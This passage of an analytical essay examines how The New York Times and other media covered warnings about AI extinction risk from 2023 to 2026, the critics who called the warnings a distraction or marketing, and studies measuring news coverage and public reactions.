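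In 2025 Times columnist Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast *Interesting Times* about a forecast that AI might become superhuman by 2027. Douthat introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse" but took the forecast seriously, admitting to two hours of "pretty dark thoughts." That September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that companies should stop building superhuman AI. Stephen Marche reviewed it for the Times and compared reading it to spending time with "the most annoying students you met," according to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

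A guest essay the next month, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025), was more sympathetic. It began with Bengio, whom Witt called an AI pioneer and the most-cited living researcher in any discipline. Bengio had told Witt that he had trouble sleeping. Witt, who wrote a history of the chipmaker Nvidia, then turned to experts' disagreement about AI. Physicists concluded within months of discovering fission that it could make a bomb, and epidemiologists agree that pandemics can happen, but Witt wrote that "half the field" can't agree on which risks of AI are real.

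This disagreement seriously weakens the Center's analogy with pandemics and nuclear war. Its statement showed that many experts were concerned, but it did not create agreement. Still, disagreement isn't evidence that AI is safe. Few people would drive across a bridge if half of engineers thought it might collapse.

### Later statements, 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute released another short statement on October 22, 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the statement built on earlier open letters, including its own. Nearly 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

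Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again. The new names included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute, listed scientists first and then faith leaders, policymakers and actors. The signatories the institute highlights include no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so "Industry Leaders Warn" would have been a poor headline here.

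The institute listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post, "and more," but did not mention the Times. An organization promoting its own statement would normally name the Times if the paper had run a prominent report, but because the list is open-ended, the omission is weak evidence that it ran none.

It is hard to tell whether the Times now describes such signatories differently. Its March 2023 coverage did not mention Bengio, its May coverage called him a "godfather", and Witt presented him as the leading researcher of his time. But Witt is a guest essayist, so his description of Bengio is not evidence of how the news desk would describe a new group of signatories.

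The people issuing the warnings changed again in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Amodei, who had signed the extinction-risk statement in 2023, was now also asking for a way to slow development, though he was not yet agreeing to use it.

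In a September post, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw the post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. It also noted that Hinton, Musk and others had given similar estimates for years.

Roose was no longer at the Times to cover it. He had announced in June that he and Newton would end *Hard Fork* in August and start their own company. According to his website, he now writes for The Atlantic and hosts a new AI podcast with Newton. He also published *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build human-level AI, drawing on more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He had kept his own opinion of the danger out of the May 2023 article, but CBS News' *Kevin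 Roose on AI* (2026) quotes him in its headline describing what people now face as "very intelligent, charming sociopaths."

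## What critics said and what studies found

Most critics in 2023 argued with the people behind the two statements. Fewer criticized journalists, and those who named The New York Times often objected to essays on its opinion pages rather than to its news reports.

### Distraction from present harms

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. On March 31, 2023, the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a statement against the letter. They supported some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had made themselves two years earlier. But they wrote, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals.

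*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, mainly criticized the Future of Life Institute and the letter's signatories. It expressed dismay at how many computing professionals had signed the letter and at the positive media coverage it had received. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, it called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist organization," meaning one that gives great weight to the very distant future. It also disagreed with the institute about the source of harms, saying that they "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." If so, a pause in training does little, because companies can keep using the systems they have. The statement called on regulators to demand transparency and accountability and to stop exploitative labor practices.

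Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have." "Ignoring" is too strong, since the letter also asked for auditing, certification and legal liability, which would apply to present harms. But those requests come late in the letter, and most of the news coverage was about the pause.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the institute that misinformation, the effect on work and safety were among the main risks of AI. Their objection was that the institute had each time picked a speculative version of the problem over one that already existed:

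- The institute feared a flood of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought disinformation was easy to produce but hard to spread, and worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
- The institute feared the automation of all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour.
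- The institute feared losing control of civilization. They pointed to chatbots that users had already tricked into leaking confidential details, and expected hackers to turn AI assistants against their owners.

They also thought containing the technology would fail. Language models cost far less than nuclear weapons, the know-how was widespread, and a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules that varied by use. The laptop point is a good argument against banning small models, but the institute had asked only for a halt to training runs beyond GPT-4, which few companies could afford.

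In a post that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the distant dangers "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them "to divert attention from present harms." He and Kapoor wrote that such worries had also diverted resources, but they gave no figures for money or staff. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West of the institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, said the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now."

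The extinction statement met the same objection on the day it came out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the history of technology gives people more reason to fear those who control a technology than the technology itself. They also noted that extinction risk had already appeared in leading publications, remarks from 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document. This makes the Center for AI Safety's suggestion that experts still struggled to raise the subject less convincing, although experts may have found it awkward to discuss at work even when it was common in the news.

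Beatrice Dias mainly criticized the press, and she named the Times. Her essay on the website Flux reproduces the headline of Roose's May 30 article above a caption accusing the paper of directing attention to "a hypothetical future AI apocalypse" instead of present oppression. In the text, she extended the criticism to recent reports in general. She wrote that journalists were leaving out Joy Buolamwini, who had shown how badly facial-recognition systems handle dark-skinned faces, and scarcely citing Gebru, who had led research predicting many of the risks that "AI elites" were now repeating.

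Dias's charge fits Roose's article, which names no skeptic and covers present harms in part of one paragraph. Earlier research also gives some support to her wider complaint that reporters mostly turn to industry leaders, computer scientists and officials. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study by Brennen and colleagues of three decades of American and British news, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space and that women made up only 6 percent of the experts. But Dias offered no evidence that people who read about extinction come to care less about bias.

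### Replies and experiments

On the day of the statement, Dan Hendrycks responded on Twitter to the charge that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is not "either/or" but "yes/and." This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two concerns exclude each other, but a weaker one to critics who say that legislators and newspapers have limited time.

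The philosopher Huw Price, who had a professional stake in the question as a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gave a similar reply to an editorial in the journal Nature that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday." In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he asked why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

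*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. If the claim is that talk of extinction distracts by feeding hype and investment, a critic has to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the rise drew attention away from present harms. The second step is the weakest, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. The argument is stronger when applied to executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation, a practice the paper accepts could distract from present harms.

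Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with their opening text, all about either catastrophic risks, present risks or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The headlines came from real stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

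Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings of present harms. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi did not report that rating.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
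| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the effects that so many tests would produce by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42 just misses the usual threshold for significance and is the best evidence the critics have, but it did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, and its more careful wording, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, describes the results better.

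The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants in the third experiment still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and takes extinction risk very seriously, thought this settled the matter. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote that the distraction claim "simply is not true." That goes too far, because participants gave their ratings right after reading a few headlines and could rate both dangers highly without choosing between them. A legislature has to decide which bill to debate first, and an editor has to decide which story gets the space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI as human, rightly takes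 the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Extinction messages may also do little to move the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilized the public in a lasting way, and that concern grows more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

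### Marketing and self-interest

Other critics asked who gained from the warnings. In the Atlantic article *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, also published as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy," Wong (2023) attributed the extinction statement to "the merchants of artificial intelligence." Wong noted that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other companies had publicly called for limited regulation in the several weeks before the statement. That August, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Hanna (2023) contrasted science that investigates real harms, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, with "glorified press releases about existential risks." Both articles are about the companies and the warnings, not the Times.

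The charge comes in two versions. One is that fear works as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor made this charge against the pause letter in March, calling it "criti-hype." They wrote that the institute had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value and so helped the company while seeming to criticize it. They were right that exam scores told people little about how useful GPT-4 would be at work, but that objection concerns the evidence of 2023 and does not carry over to later systems.

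Critics also alleged regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The charge fits the pause letter poorly, because a pause would have delayed the leading laboratories and cost them money, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. It is more plausible for the May statement, because Altman was then promoting licenses for the makers of large models, and large companies can afford a license more easily than small ones. However, the statement itself contains no policy.

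The usual reply is that many signatories had nothing to sell. A commenter on *Statement on AI extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was glad to see signatories who had not been very vocal about the issue before, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. It is hard to see how any of them would profit from making chatbots look powerful, so "merchants" is a poor description of the whole list. This does not clear the executives, whose interests are a good reason to ask for evidence from someone else. Hinton and Bengio were in a position to give it.

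Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in March that talk of catastrophe helped AI companies. The Times's later headline, "Industry Leaders Warn," made it easier to suspect that the extinction-risk statement served those companies. Goudarzi likewise attributed the statement to "industry professionals" in her opening sentence. Roose's choice of sources probably mattered more than the headline. He devoted five paragraphs to Altman, and a reader who knew the statement only from his article had good reason to wonder what OpenAI wanted.

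A month later, the Times published a critical guest essay, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023). It began with both statements, then argued that people should worry more about the free-market ideology of those promoting human-level AI.

### Panic in the press

In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, blamed the mass media because "AI Doomerism" was becoming mainstream. She found tabloid headlines such as "Attack of the psycho chatbot" funny, but objected that prestigious outlets had started to promote "the same level of populist scaremongering." Her example was a Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called "If we don't master AI, it will master us."

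The three were outside contributors, so their essay is evidence of what the paper's opinion editors were willing to print, but not about Metz, Schmidt or Roose. The same problem applies to *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025), a Fox News column published two years later. Kurtz asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI," quoted Stephen Witt's essay on Bengio, and called Witt a columnist, although he was a guest contributor. Kurtz admitted that he found the essay "pretty frightening" himself.

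Weiss-Blatt's later criticism is better supported. In her 2026 review of *The AI Doc*, a documentary that features Harris prominently, she pointed out that his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" within the community concerned with existential risk. Viewers should know about the grant, although it doesn't make Harris wrong.

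Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* extends this criticism to the press as a whole. It argues that two communities, rationalists and effective altruists, shape the discussion of AI risk, and that reporters should say so. The Times did better than this implies, because Metz described both groups in March and June 2023, although he conflated them.

Unlike Weiss-Blatt, Mowshowitz praised the Times and CNN for keeping their reports on the May statement focused on extinction risk. The two agree about what the outlets did but judge it differently because they disagree about whether extinction is a serious danger. Researchers have also tried to measure whether the press as a whole gave the subject too much space.

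### Counting the news

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI news from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular websites. They used software to sort sentences about AI by the kind of situation described. The "Warning" category, which almost always depends on the word "warn" or a form of it, became up to three times as common after the release. Two researchers also checked 400 sentences about danger by hand. They found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

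This is solid evidence that news coverage became more alarming, but much of the alarm was unrelated to extinction. The rise came largely from mentions of specific misuses such as fraud, while mentions of vague or very broad threats roughly doubled. The study period ends the day after the extinction statement, so it includes the whole argument over the pause letter. The researchers left out the Times because of its paywall. One of them, Johanna Björklund, had opposed the pause letter in the Reuters report that March, though the counting method leaves little room for her view to affect the results.

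Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured existential risk separately from other risks. They collected 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned some harm from AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of all these articles and 6.7 percent of those from North America. Societal risks, such as economic damage and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the full sample. The share for existential risk would be lower among all articles on AI, since the researchers excluded those that mentioned no harm. They classified the articles with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sometimes disagreed with human coders, so the percentages are approximate, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make extinction a leading theme of AI news.

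Two other samples do contain Times articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 12,385 articles from six countries, including 366 from the Times website. It put existential danger in a broad category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations," which appeared in 20.1 percent of the American articles. That category can also include articles about chatbots getting facts wrong, so the figure doesn't measure extinction coverage. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the 366 may not be typical of the Times.

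Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used 721 Times articles, the better of the two samples. They used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 AI articles from 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5 points once they controlled for how negative each article was. They concluded that North American news is gloomy in general, not especially about AI.

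That conclusion is less secure than it looks. They asked the models how each article portrayed AI, not how gloomy it was overall. An article that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so their adjustment may have removed some of the concern about AI that they were trying to isolate. The gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out, so the result does not depend on the Times. But their "caution" keywords cover privacy, fairness and transparency as well as risk, so an article on biased hiring software could count as easily as one on extinction.

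None of these studies reports how often the Times itself wrote about extinction. They also count a prominent report and a short item equally, and they combine the spring of 2023 with a year or more of other coverage. A newspaper could mention extinction in very few of its articles and still give it great weight for one week in May. A few reporters can also have a large influence. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, and Metz wrote more than 200 of them.
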